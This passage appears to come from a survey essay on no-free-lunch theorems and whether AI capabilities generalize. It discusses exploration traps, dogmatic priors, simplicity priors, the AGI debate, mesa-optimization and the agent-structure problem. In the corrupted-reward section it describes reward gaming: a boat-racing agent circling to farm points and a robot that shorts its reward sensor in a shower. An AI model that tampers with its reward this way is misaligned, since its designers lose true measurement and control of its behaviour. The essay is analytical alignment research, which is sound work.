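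Cohen and colleagues use "incapacitated" to describe advanced agents in the real world. Even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm, so an agent with no means to destroy itself has lost many ordinary abilities. They say the word doesn't fit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

An agent can avoid this outcome if it stops testing some possibilities. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action will never give a reward. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps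 choosing the first action and won't discover it if the second starts giving rewards at step 500.

So an agent that can't rule out any computable environment has to accept failure in some of them or, under the assumption above, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. This is a stronger version of step 3 for learning agents that needs no averaging. It doesn't imply that ordinary trained systems will be destroyed or incapacitated, because they aren't guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment. An agent with a weaker guarantee can also be much safer. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

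### When the reward signal is wrong

So far, the agent has always seen its true score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that may see a false one. In one example, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to get a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. In another, a household robot learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

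They prove that if any true reward and any kind of corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose the robot has ten hours to divide between the shower and baking cakes, and its sensor shows the maximum reward for both. In one world, baking truly earns 1 point per hour and showering earns nothing. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The robot sees the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends k hours in the shower, it loses k points in the first world and 10 − k in the second. One of these losses must be at least 5, half of the maximum loss of 10.

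The general proof pairs every world with a mirror world. A situation with true reward r in the first world has true reward 1 − r in the mirror world, and the corruption changes so that the agent receives the same signals in both. A policy therefore misses in one world whatever reward it gains in the other.

Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between the signal and the truth. They also consider environments with no traps, plenty of high-reward situations, and a limit on how many situations can be corrupt. Even there, an agent that reasons carefully about possible corruption can come close to the maximum regret. They get better results by giving the agent other sources of information, such as stories about what people value. Choosing at random among high-reward situations also helps if those situations greatly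 outnumber the corrupt ones.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a similar result for an agent that cannot learn its true reward. In the worst case, every policy loses at least half of the value at stake. Having a person tell the agent the true reward later often doesn't help if the agent must first make an irreversible choice. For example, the agent might learn which room it was supposed to reach only after a door has locked behind it.

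These theorems limit how reliably an agent can pursue the goal its designers intended, but an agent that misses that goal may still be competent. Examples are the maze agent that goes to red objects instead of doors and the boat that was very good at collecting points.

### An exception for self-play

Self-play is an exception to the no-free-lunch result, even when every problem has equal weight. In self-play, a program plays practice games against itself or its copies, and a champion chosen from this training then plays an outside opponent. Wolpert and Macready proved in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) that some ways of training and choosing a champion are better than others on average over all possible games.

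In their simplest example, the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every combination has a payoff of ½ or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff tables. A "move" here can be a complete strategy for a game such as checkers. The opponent picks the reply that is worst for the champion, so the value of a move is its lowest payoff.

Suppose the program tests one reply to each move in practice, and the first move pays ½ and the second pays 1. The first move's worst case is then certain to be ½. The second move has one untested reply, which is equally likely to pay ½ or 1, so its worst case averages ¾. The program should choose the second move, because its worst case can't be lower than the first's.

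Across all 16 tables, a program that chooses the move with the better practice result averages 0.6875, while one that chooses the move with the worse result averages 0.5625. The first program never does worse than the second on any table, so its advantage on some tables isn't offset by losses on others.

As in the original theorem, the untested payoffs are fair coin flips. In ordinary search, the score depends only on values that the method has found, but here it also depends on replies that nobody has tested. If a move gets a bad result during practice, its worst case is at least that bad, so practice gives information about the final score even though it gives none about the untested replies.

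It also matters which games the program practices. Suppose there are nine moves with nine possible replies to each, payoffs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the program has nine practice games. With no practice, the move it chooses has an average worst-case payoff of 0.100. If the program tests one reply to each move, this average rises to about 0.111. If it tests all nine replies to a single move and keeps that move only if its lowest payoff is above 0.100, the average rises to about 0.135.

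The advantage doesn't require a perfect opponent. In the 16-table example, with the same practice results, the better choice keeps its full lead of ¼ even if the opponent knows only a quarter of the payoffs. It does require a champion, however. Wolpert and Macready find that the original tie still holds in typical biological coevolution, where species adapt to one another and nobody selects a champion for a final contest. *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, a 2008 follow-up, described which kinds of coevolution are exempt from the theorem as a question that was still open.

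The exception doesn't explain why trained game players are strong. It would also hold in a game where coin flips decided every result, whereas a good Go program relies on regularities in Go. It doesn't guarantee that a champion can't be beaten either, as people who attack Go programs have found. Wolpert and Macready note that practice guarantees nothing about a move's worst case until it has covered every reply to that move. In the game with nine moves and nine replies, a program could play 72 of the 81 possible practice games and still have one untested reply to each move, which might be the worst reply to that move.

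## Whether a structured world removes the limit, and whether general AI is ruled out

The last step of the argument is that a trained system's capabilities will not generalize far. Some authors go further and conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible, or that the phrase has no coherent meaning.

### The claim that the theorems rule out general AI

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that if AGI is defined as covering every task a computer could perform, the no-free-lunch theorem makes it unachievable, because no single method works best on every problem. If the definition covers only the tasks that people can do, or only the useful ones, they argue that it contradicts itself, because the intelligence it describes isn't general.

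They don't accept people as an example of general intelligence either. It isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever. They also cite the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote in 2019 that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense. They agree with him about the limits but object to his still using the word "general".

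Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputed LeCun's view in a post on X in December 2025, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every computable environment. In Hassabis's view, brains are general in the sense that they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

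The theorems don't settle this dispute. They cover only cases that a learner hasn't seen, so a brain or another learner could still be able to memorize any table once it has seen every entry. But the theorems imply that no learner, including a brain, can beat chance on the missing entries of every table.

*The Relativity of AGI* holds that generality is always relative to some range of tasks, and supports this with several theorems. One shows that if a list of tasks can be weighted in any way, the average score an agent can guarantee is its score on its worst task, because one possible weighting puts all the weight on that task. Another shows that an agent with any weakness can stop qualifying as general when the weighting shifts toward that weakness.

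The paper says that arbitrarily small shifts are enough, but its proof uses a shift larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks and the definition allows failure on 5%, the agent still passes this part of the definition after any shift that moves less than 4% of the weight. The paper concludes that claims of AGI with no stated range of tasks are undefined, not false, and it doesn't deny that AI systems are becoming more capable.

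### The reply that our world is ordered

Steven Byrnes in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky on the reference site Arbital, and the explainer *what are the no free lunch theorems* all give much the same reply. Our world is ordered, and people who talk about general intelligence mean success across the tasks it contains, not on every conceivable table of values.

This reply refutes the claim that general AI is impossible. The theorem rules out a method that is best on every problem, but a system could be very good at every task anyone cares about and still do badly on problems with no pattern. A robot that could clean every home on Earth would be a general-purpose cleaner in the ordinary sense, even if it would fail in an imaginary home where dust moved away from it.

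The reply doesn't show that any particular system will generalize. As Wolpert objects, an uneven weighting of problems does not by itself favor any particular method. Among the two-button machines, for example, the reversing environments are as orderly as the steady ones, but they favor switch-if-paid over repeat-if-paid. To choose between the two policies, we need to know which kind of order the world has.

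The AI researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso concludes from this that an explanation of why a method learns well is incomplete if it names no regularity in the world that the method exploits. One popular explanation for the success of neural networks is that a large enough network can approximate any function. That explanation is incomplete by this standard because it describes only the network. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that histograms can also approximate any function.

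### Simplicity as the regularity

Simplicity is the most ambitious proposal for a regularity that all our problems share. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A function's complexity is the complexity of its full table of values, so functions without patterns have nearly the highest complexity possible.

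A *simplicity prior* halves the weight of a function for every extra bit in its shortest program:

$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

Here K(f) is the length of that program in bits. We get nearly the same prior if we run random coin flips as a computer program and see which function it computes, because a particular short program turns up far more often than a particular long one.

Under this prior, search methods no longer all perform equally on average, because shuffling a function's values can change its weight. A table with half a million 0s followed by half a million 1s has a short program, but almost every shuffled version of it needs a program of nearly a million bits, so the prior gives the orderly table far more weight than almost any shuffled one.

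*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a prior of this kind to prove that some learner beats chance on unseen binary labels. Suppose the learner has seen the labels of all but a few cases, and every label is 1. The function that equals 1 everywhere keeps a fixed share of the prior's weight, however many cases there are. A function with an exception among the unseen cases needs a longer program, because the program must also describe where the exception is. The total weight of such functions shrinks toward zero as the number of cases grows, so the learner should guess 1. On all other functions, it can at least match chance by giving whichever constant answer does better, so its average error is below one half.

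Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since the error might be only slightly below one half. They get a stronger result for a learner that always picks the simplest function that fits its examples. If there are n cases in total and the learner sees the labels of a small fraction θ of them, chosen at random, its error rate on the rest is at most about

$$\frac{2K(f)}{\theta n}$$

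For example, suppose there are a million cases and the shortest program for the true rule is 1,000 bits long. A learner that sees 10% of the labels will mislabel at most about 2% of the rest. This estimate leaves out some constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at a few hundred bits each. For a patternless function, K(f) is about as large as n, and the bound is useless.

The guarantee also depends on which labels the learner sees. In one of their examples, the cases are the 16 four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and each string's label is its first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight, every label is 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which gets the other eight wrong. A random half of the cases would very likely have revealed the true rule.

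The example bears directly on step 4, because the world follows a simple rule and the learner is biased toward simple rules, yet the learner fails completely outside its training range. A bias toward simplicity isn't enough by itself for a system to generalize to cases its training left out. Its training must also cover a wide enough range of cases to show that a simpler rule is wrong.

### A smaller gain for search

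Simplicity helps search much less. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) measured a method by how many points it must check before it finds the highest possible value. They proved in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that, under the simplicity prior, some methods beat others but, given weak assumptions, no method that a computer can run does much better than random search.

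The needle-in-a-haystack functions show why the gain is small. With a million points, specifying the needle's position takes about 20 bits, so each function gets roughly a millionth of some fixed amount of weight, and the million functions together get about that fixed amount. With a trillion points, specifying the position takes about 40 bits, but there are a trillion functions, so their combined weight is nearly the same. A method can check the easily described positions first, but most positions have no short description, so the average search still takes a number of checks proportional to the size of the space.

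So simplicity alone can't explain why practical search methods work so well. They must exploit narrower regularities, such as the fact that swapping two stops on a delivery route usually changes its length only a little.

### Whether neural networks prefer simplicity

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data are simple, that neural networks are biased toward simple functions, and that this match explains why one kind of model can handle many different problems.

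They begin with their own no-free-lunch theorem, based on the fact that a classifier that beats chance can also compress the labels. Suppose a program predicts each of a million yes-or-no labels with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. We can use it to store the labels in about 971,000 bits, which saves 29,000. But labels from fair coin flips can almost never be compressed, so a program that does this well on them must almost certainly be at least about 29,000 bits long itself and hold as much information about the labels as it saves.

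Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on two standard image collections and a range of data tables, then used the networks to compress the labels. On both image collections and most of the tables, the result was much smaller than the original labels, even including the network and the code needed to run it. Real data therefore can't plausibly come from the even weighting that the theorems use.

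To test the networks' own preference, the researchers arranged numbers from tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into grids and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Neighboring cells in these grids are unrelated. The networks still learned to predict the labels, and the trained networks could be compressed enough to guarantee most of their accuracy on new cases.

Goldblum and colleagues also report that the language model GPT-3 was far more likely to produce simple number sequences than complex ones, and that this bias was stronger in larger versions. Even networks with random settings were more likely to produce simple sequences. This is the most important of their results for the no-free-lunch debate, because an untrained network has learned nothing from data, so its bias must come from its design and the way its designers set its starting values.

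This is good evidence against the common advice that each new problem needs a specially designed learner. It is weaker evidence about how far a single trained system will generalize. The guarantees cover new cases from the same source as the training data, and Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner can't learn and unfamiliar inputs that a trained model gets wrong. One training method could succeed on both photographs and flight delays, given examples of each, but a network trained only on photographs would not be able to predict flight delays.

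### Simplicity doesn't settle how to act

A string's complexity depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. But a fixed translator can convert programs from any general-purpose language into another, so switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant. The guaranteed limit on a predictor's total errors therefore also changes by only a limited amount.

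AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, using the same weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure if both use the same programming language to define simplicity.

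*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this result fails if the two languages differ. The paper constructs a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent is almost certain that any departure from a given policy leads to zero reward forever. If the policy is to sit still and rewards run from 0 to 1, the prior can make the agent expect less than 0.01 from moving. The agent will then never move as long as it expects more than 0.01 from sitting still.

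Experience doesn't correct this belief. An agent that sits still sees the same things whether or not the threat is real, so it never gets any evidence against it. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a point for each digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, although random guessing would get half. (If the agent cares only about its next reward, the threat has no force and the agent learns to predict well.)

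AIXI can score close to the minimum on the original measure if the policy it is made to stick to is bad enough. It can also score badly if AIXI is left unchanged and the measure is changed. Suppose the new measure puts 99% of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Under some prior of this kind, even a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

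Requiring the new language to be close to the old one doesn't easily rule out these priors, because any program for the original machine needs only seven extra bits to run on the machine behind the 0.01 example. Leike and Hutter, the latter of whom invented AIXI, conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of language. Extra exploration would help the agent escape a bad prior, but it brings back the dangers that Cohen and colleagues described.

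The result shows that preferring simple environments is not enough to guarantee competent action. Unlike a predictor, which learns the right answer after every guess, an agent finds out only what follows from the actions it takes. The result doesn't show that real systems have dogmatic priors, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces them.

### Past problems cannot justify the next guess

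We might be able to learn a prior instead of choosing one. People have solved many problems, and we could use the methods that worked on those to infer what to expect from the next one. Machine-learning researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland, shows that the theorem applies here too. We can treat each problem as a single entry in a larger table. If all such tables are equally likely, the entries seen so far carry no information about the next.

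For example, suppose a learner is given 100 functions in a row, each of them one of the eight functions on points a, b and c. It sees all the values of each function, and every function is non-decreasing. If all sequences of functions are equally likely, the 101st is still equally likely to be any of the eight, so the chance that it is non-decreasing is still one half.

Evolution doesn't remove the limit either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day brings a new input, and only the creatures that return that number survive. After three days, every survivor has given three correct answers, but if the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one in 19 of them will survive the fourth day, the same rate as on the first. Selection removes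 creatures that were wrong in the past, which improves later survival only if creatures in the original population that were right on some inputs were also more likely to be right on others.

Structure in the natural world probably does remove the no-free-lunch limit. Molecules that combine at random form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so functions that a simple mechanism can compute are common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that this bias has to exist before selection begins.

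They raise the same difficulty for Goldblum and colleagues, who argue from the past success of neural networks on real data. Any argument from past success assumes that new problems will resemble old ones. They also ask in which language real data is simple, since every prior favors simplicity in some language that gives short names to whatever that prior makes likely.

These objections show that experience alone cannot prove that the next problem will be like earlier ones, as Hume argued, but they give no reason to expect that it will be different. Engineers who assume some continuity between past and future can still use experience to judge how far a system will generalize, as people do in every other part of life.

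### Simplicity relative to what we already know

Ebtekar and colleagues then offer their own answer and illustrate it with a function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Given that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11, the task is to predict its output for 0.

About 288 quintillion functions fit these three facts, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, which gives 0. But the following formula also fits, where mod 19 means taking the remainder after division by 19:

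$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

It gives 9. There are 130,321 formulas of degree three or less, so it's no surprise that one of them fits, and only 361 straight-line formulas. But f₂ also belongs to a family of just 361 formulas, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², so family size doesn't make the line better evidence. Exactly one member of each small family fits the three facts. In standard learning theory, a small family protects against overfitting, meaning a good fit to the examples that fails on new cases, but the theory doesn't determine which small family to choose.

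The second family seems like a cheat because nobody would have had a reason to choose it before seeing the data. Ebtekar and colleagues build on this intuition, following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A simple program can settle on "return the input" after the first example. To pick out f₂ that early, a program would need to contain information equivalent to the examples it hasn't seen. They call methods of the first sort *accessible* and propose aiming to do nearly as well as any accessible method, since losing to a method we had no way of finding shouldn't worry us.

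Accessibility depends on what someone already has. The full text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of characters to write out, but anyone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command. Program length is therefore measured on a computer that can consult all the information at hand. This also solves much of the problem of choosing a language, since the computer can look up any language we know.

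Their main theorem uses *log loss*, which scores a predictor by the probability it assigned to what happened. The loss is one bit if that probability was ½, two bits if it was ¼, and zero if it was 1. Over 100 events, a predictor that always assigns probability 0.9 to the true outcome has a total loss of about 15 bits, compared with 100 bits for one that always assigns it 0.5.

*Solomonoff induction* predicts with a mixture of all possible programs, giving shorter programs more weight. Suppose one program has a weight of 1/1,024. The mixture then gives any sequence of events at least 1/1,024 of the probability that this program gives it. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the mixture's total log loss is at most 10 bits more than the program's, however long the sequence is.

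This bound is poor if the program is long, so Ebtekar and colleagues replace the length of the program with the useful information it contains:

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le I^q(p : x) + c$$

Here x is the data, q is the information at hand, and M^q is the mixture with access to q. The rival predictor μ_p runs a program p. L is log loss, c is a constant that depends only on the basic computer, and I^q(p : x) is the number of bits of information p gives about x beyond what q gives. A rival can therefore beat the mixture by no more than a constant plus the extra information its program contains about the data.

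For instance, a program that contains the results of next year's 1,000 evenly matched games could beat the mixture by about 1,000 bits. A program that contains a million random digits would gain essentially nothing from them, because the digits are unrelated to the games. The paper also proves that no small program can create this useful kind of information, so nobody can write the first program without the results.

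The theorem doesn't assume that the world is simple, and it doesn't guarantee that the mixture will predict well. If the games are really coin flips, the mixture does no better than chance, and neither does any rival without inside information. By Garriga-Alonso's rule, the theorem can't by itself explain why AI models succeed. It implies that no accessible method would have done much better, but explaining why any of them did well still requires some regularity in the data.

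The mixture also cannot be computed, because nobody can determine in general which programs will ever finish. Putnam's construction applies to any predictor that a real computer could run, so another predictor that takes about the same time to compute can beat it by an unlimited amount. Ebtekar and colleagues offer the mixture as an ideal for unlimited computing power and set aside the tradeoff with computing time. Some philosophers, including Sterkenburg, dispute that Solomonoff induction should count as an ideal at all.

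The theorem covers only prediction. It assumes that the right answer appears after every guess and that the guesses don't affect what comes next. It therefore doesn't protect an agent from traps or from the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter.

The evidence that neural networks come close to this ideal is preliminary, as the paper acknowledges. One result it cites is that a disproportionate share of a wide network's random settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, which looks like a built-in bias toward simplicity. But a narrow network isn't the same as a short program, and nobody has shown that the bias extends to all short programs or how it affects ordinary training.

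Other researchers trained networks on the output of random programs, and the networks learned to approximate Solomonoff induction on new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the training data can't fully explain this success, since the theorems allow any behavior on inputs outside the data. The networks must already have had a suitable bias, which Ebtekar and colleagues want researchers to test for before training.

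### The case for specialization

Goldfeder and colleagues give a second argument against general AI, which they present as another way to state the no-free-lunch theorem. A system with finite energy can concentrate it on a few tasks or spread it over many. If it spreads the energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a specialist will do better on its own tasks.

The argument from finite resources is separate from the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems hold even for methods with unlimited energy, memory and computing power, and specialists have no advantage under them, since every method performs equally well when averaged over all problems. The argument from finite resources doesn't depend on that average. It would apply even in a perfectly orderly world, so pointing out that our world is ordered doesn't answer it.

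Memory is the clearest example of the limit. For a task with 60 yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no answer, a full table of answers has 2^60 entries and takes up about 144,000 terabytes. Almost no such table can be compressed much, so a computer or brain with less memory than this can't store most of them, no matter how it learns. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. But that fraction treats every table as equally important, and nearly all the tables people can't represent have no pattern.

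For tasks that people care about, how much a system loses by covering many of them depends on what they have in common. A system that learns arithmetic once and uses it for both taxes and physics doesn't need to split its effort between the two. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when they share structure, but also point to *negative transfer*, in which tasks compete for the same parts of a network and performance on them gets worse. Planning provides another reason to specialize. Even some simple kinds of planning problem require an unmanageable amount of work in the worst case, but an agent that handles only a limited range of situations can use shortcuts that work there.

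Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which its developers designed solely to predict the shapes of proteins. They expect that a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will fold proteins less well than a specialist, unless it contains specialized parts of its own. They give up much of their claim by allowing this exception, because some large models already send each input to one of several specialized parts, and a user who gets both jobs done has little reason to care how the system divides the work.

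A generalist can also be better than people at every task even if it is weaker at each one than the best specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues don't deny this. In place of AGI, they propose aiming for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. One definition of AGI they reject is Hassabis's, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. Their proposed system would meet that definition once it had adapted.

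## What success in many environments shows about a system's inner workings

No system can do well in every conceivable environment, but a system might do well in every environment that anyone has tried. Whether it also does well in a new one depends on its inner workings, which can differ between systems that behave the same way in tests. The short article *Behavior versus structure* compares such systems to sorting programs, which can produce the same sorted lists by quite different methods.

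The article also claims, too strongly, that a system with the inner structure of an agent will keep behaving like an agent in new situations. The chess engine with the broken feed keeps its whole search and still loses. The reverse question is whether a system that does well across a wide set of environments must contain something that will work in new ones.

### Stored responses and search

Suppose Ana and Ben deliver packages in the same city. Ana has memorized a good route to each of her 100 addresses, and Ben has a map and works out a route for each delivery. On an ordinary day Ana is faster, because she doesn't have to plan. When a bridge closes, Ben crosses it off his map and finds a detour, while all of Ana's routes over the bridge fail until she learns new ones. But if nobody tells Ben about the closure, his map is wrong, and he gets stuck at the river just as Ana does.

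In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, Beren Millidge calls Ben's method *direct optimization* and Ana's *amortized optimization*. A direct optimizer works out a response to each situation on the spot. An amortized optimizer uses many solved examples to learn a function that maps situations directly to responses. Training it takes a lot of computation, but that computation is "amortized", or spread, over many later uses that each take little.

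Direct optimization takes a lot of computation for every decision. A chess program that considers 30 options at each turn and looks six turns ahead must examine 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play, while a trained network can choose a move after a single pass through its layers. Planning is even harder when there are many possible actions, chance plays a large part, or the planner can't see everything that matters. But the chess program needs only the rules of the game and enough computing power, whereas Millidge estimates that a purely amortized player would have to see millions of games.

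An amortized system fits a function to its training cases, so it can respond sensibly to new cases that resemble them. Its inductive bias determines how far it can generalize. Millidge doubts that it can generalize arbitrarily far, because more computing power only makes such a system better at modeling its training data. For instance, if asked for a textbook from the year 2100, a language model that had learned its data perfectly would produce what people today write when they imagine such a textbook.

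Many systems combine search with stored responses. The Go program AlphaGo used learned guesses to decide which moves to search and to judge positions without playing them out. According to the psychological research that Millidge summarizes, people also act from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when it is new and they have the energy. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mostly on stored responses. When a hybrid fails in a new environment, the fault may lie in the search, the learned guesses that guide it, or the model of the world it searches.

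### When training favors learned search

Programmers wrote AlphaGo's search by hand. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know when training itself would produce a search, which would make the trained system a mesa-optimizer. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, their post on the question, offers a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates.

Suppose training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N situations that each require a completely different policy. If training spends everything on stored responses, each situation gets P/N bits. Training could instead spend f(x) bits on building a search that supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then gets

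$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose P is 1,000 and a search that provides 20 bits in each situation takes 400 bits to build. With 10 situations, stored responses alone provide 100 bits each, and adding the search lowers this to 80. With 100 situations, stored responses alone provide only 10 bits each, and adding the search raises this to 26. The two approaches are equal at 20 situations.

The model assumes that no two situations have anything in common, which favors search. But if one habit works in a thousand situations, the system has to store it only once. The post concedes that many of the model's assumptions are questionable.

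A second argument in the post is that training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search program can be a very short way to write down a very complicated policy. In a maze with 1,000 forks, a list of the correct turns takes about 1,000 bits, but a program that can solve any maze may be shorter. So a training procedure with a strong enough bias toward short programs could produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze. This works only if the task has some structure to exploit. The post notes that a classifier trained on random noise would gain little from compression, and such noise dominates the equally weighted average in the no-free-lunch theorems.

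There are other reasons to doubt that a network will learn to search. Most training methods improve a network in small steps, and half of a search algorithm may not improve performance at all. Penalizing running time favors stored responses, as does a network design that can't save intermediate results. Some tasks are also too easy to need search. For example, a few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Millidge adds that a single pass through a typical network has a fixed number of steps, which leaves little room for branching search. However, a language model can spread a search over many passes by writing text and reading it back.

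### New goals and new worlds

Practical search depends on heuristics, which are shortcuts for deciding what to consider first. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, describes a search procedure that accepts a wide range of goals. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it might look for a route through Sacramento, and it can find the way to Sacramento by running again on that smaller problem.

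Wentworth expects many of the heuristics in trained systems to be specific to an environment but not to a goal. For example, "take the interstate for most of a long drive" helps a driver reach either Phoenix or Seattle, but it doesn't help on a sailing trip. Subgoals that serve almost any purpose are similar. Getting money, for instance, is useful only in a society that uses money.

If Wentworth is right, a trained system could successfully pursue new goals in a familiar environment and still fail at its usual goal in an unfamiliar one. This would support step 4 of the argument by giving a reason to expect the losses in unfamiliar environments in particular, which the no-free-lunch theorems can't do. It would also mean that success on new tasks is weak evidence of success in new environments. So far, Wentworth's case is only an informal argument about what training is likely to find.

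### The agent structure problem

A proof that success requires search would settle more than these arguments can. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth says he would like a theorem showing that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes, it very likely contains a world model and a search process. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a proof.

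Wentworth requires these to be real components. The search process has to take in a goal, return a plan, and exchange almost no other information with the rest of the system. He gives no credit for a proof only that a system behaves as if it had such parts, and he rejects any framework in which the agent can see the full state of the world.

He asks more of a disproof, which would have to work for every plausible way of making the claim precise. In particular, it couldn't rely on completely arbitrary environments. He compares relying on them to "proving" that learning is impossible because arbitrary functions take too many examples to learn, an argument close to the no-free-lunch theorem for learning.

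Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, works out what a theorem about agent structure might look like. He considers running every policy in a set for a fixed time in each of a set of environments, then discarding the policies that score too low. He hopes that the remaining policies have something like a world model, a planning component and a representation of what they value.

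There are at least two ways a system can succeed in many environments without planning. If all the environments are mazes without loops, a policy that keeps to the left wall always reaches the end, and it contains nothing that resembles planning. Varied environments rule out such tricks but still allow look-up tables, which list an action for every possible sequence of observations. A table can exactly match the behavior of any policy that does well for a limited time.

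Altair proposes to exclude lookup tables by limiting the length of policies. With two possible observations per step, a table needs more than a billion rows for the 30th step alone. A policy that behaves as well but fits within the limit must use some kind of compression, and Altair hopes that this compression will be the structure of an agent. The limit can't be too tight, though, because a ten-line program can't do well in a complicated world.

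Ideally, a formula would take a policy's length, running time and score and give the least amount of agent structure the policy must have. But nobody has defined "amount of agent structure", and Altair leaves several other terms undefined. There is not yet a conjecture that someone could try to prove.

It may also be hard to say where a world model ends and planning begins. A comment on Wentworth's post describes a system that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly samples possible models of the world. Each time, it adjusts the plan slightly toward what would work in that model, with larger adjustments for models that fit the evidence better. In the long run it should reach the same plan as a system that first builds a model and then plans, but its memory never contains a model of what it believes the world is like. The commenter thinks the most efficient version might still have to separate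 modeling from planning. *Searching for Search* adds that researchers can name clear examples of search but can't say what the general category includes.

### A small theorem about simple machines

A theorem of roughly the desired kind exists for policies that are finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and takes the action assigned to the state it ends in. Here the input describes the starting point, the goal and everything that has happened so far.

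The theorem uses a series of environments, each containing the previous one plus new starting points or goals. A policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success over all starting points and goals, and its robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environments grow.

In any single environment, a large enough lookup table can get arbitrarily close to perfect performance, so we can't infer a system's structure from a high score there. But a table has a finite number of rows and takes a default action in every case they don't cover. However large the environment grows, the table can therefore outperform a policy that always takes that default action by at most a fixed amount.

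If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every one-action policy, the policy can't be a table. It must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. Since the machine has finitely many states, it must contain loops that allow arbitrarily long inputs to lead to each of these actions.

The theorem does let us infer structure from behavior, but the structure is very slight. Even a machine that goes left if its input ends in 0 and right if it ends in 1 has it. The inference also depends on how performance grows across an endless series of environments, which no finite test can establish.

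### How a policy reveals a world model

More can be proved about world models than about search. The good regulator theorem of 1970 supposedly showed that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that even a controller that always takes the same action would count as a model under this theorem, and they prove a stronger result.

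The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent always sees the current state, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can't get trapped. The agent receives a goal such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" or "fix the machine, or else find an engineer". The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

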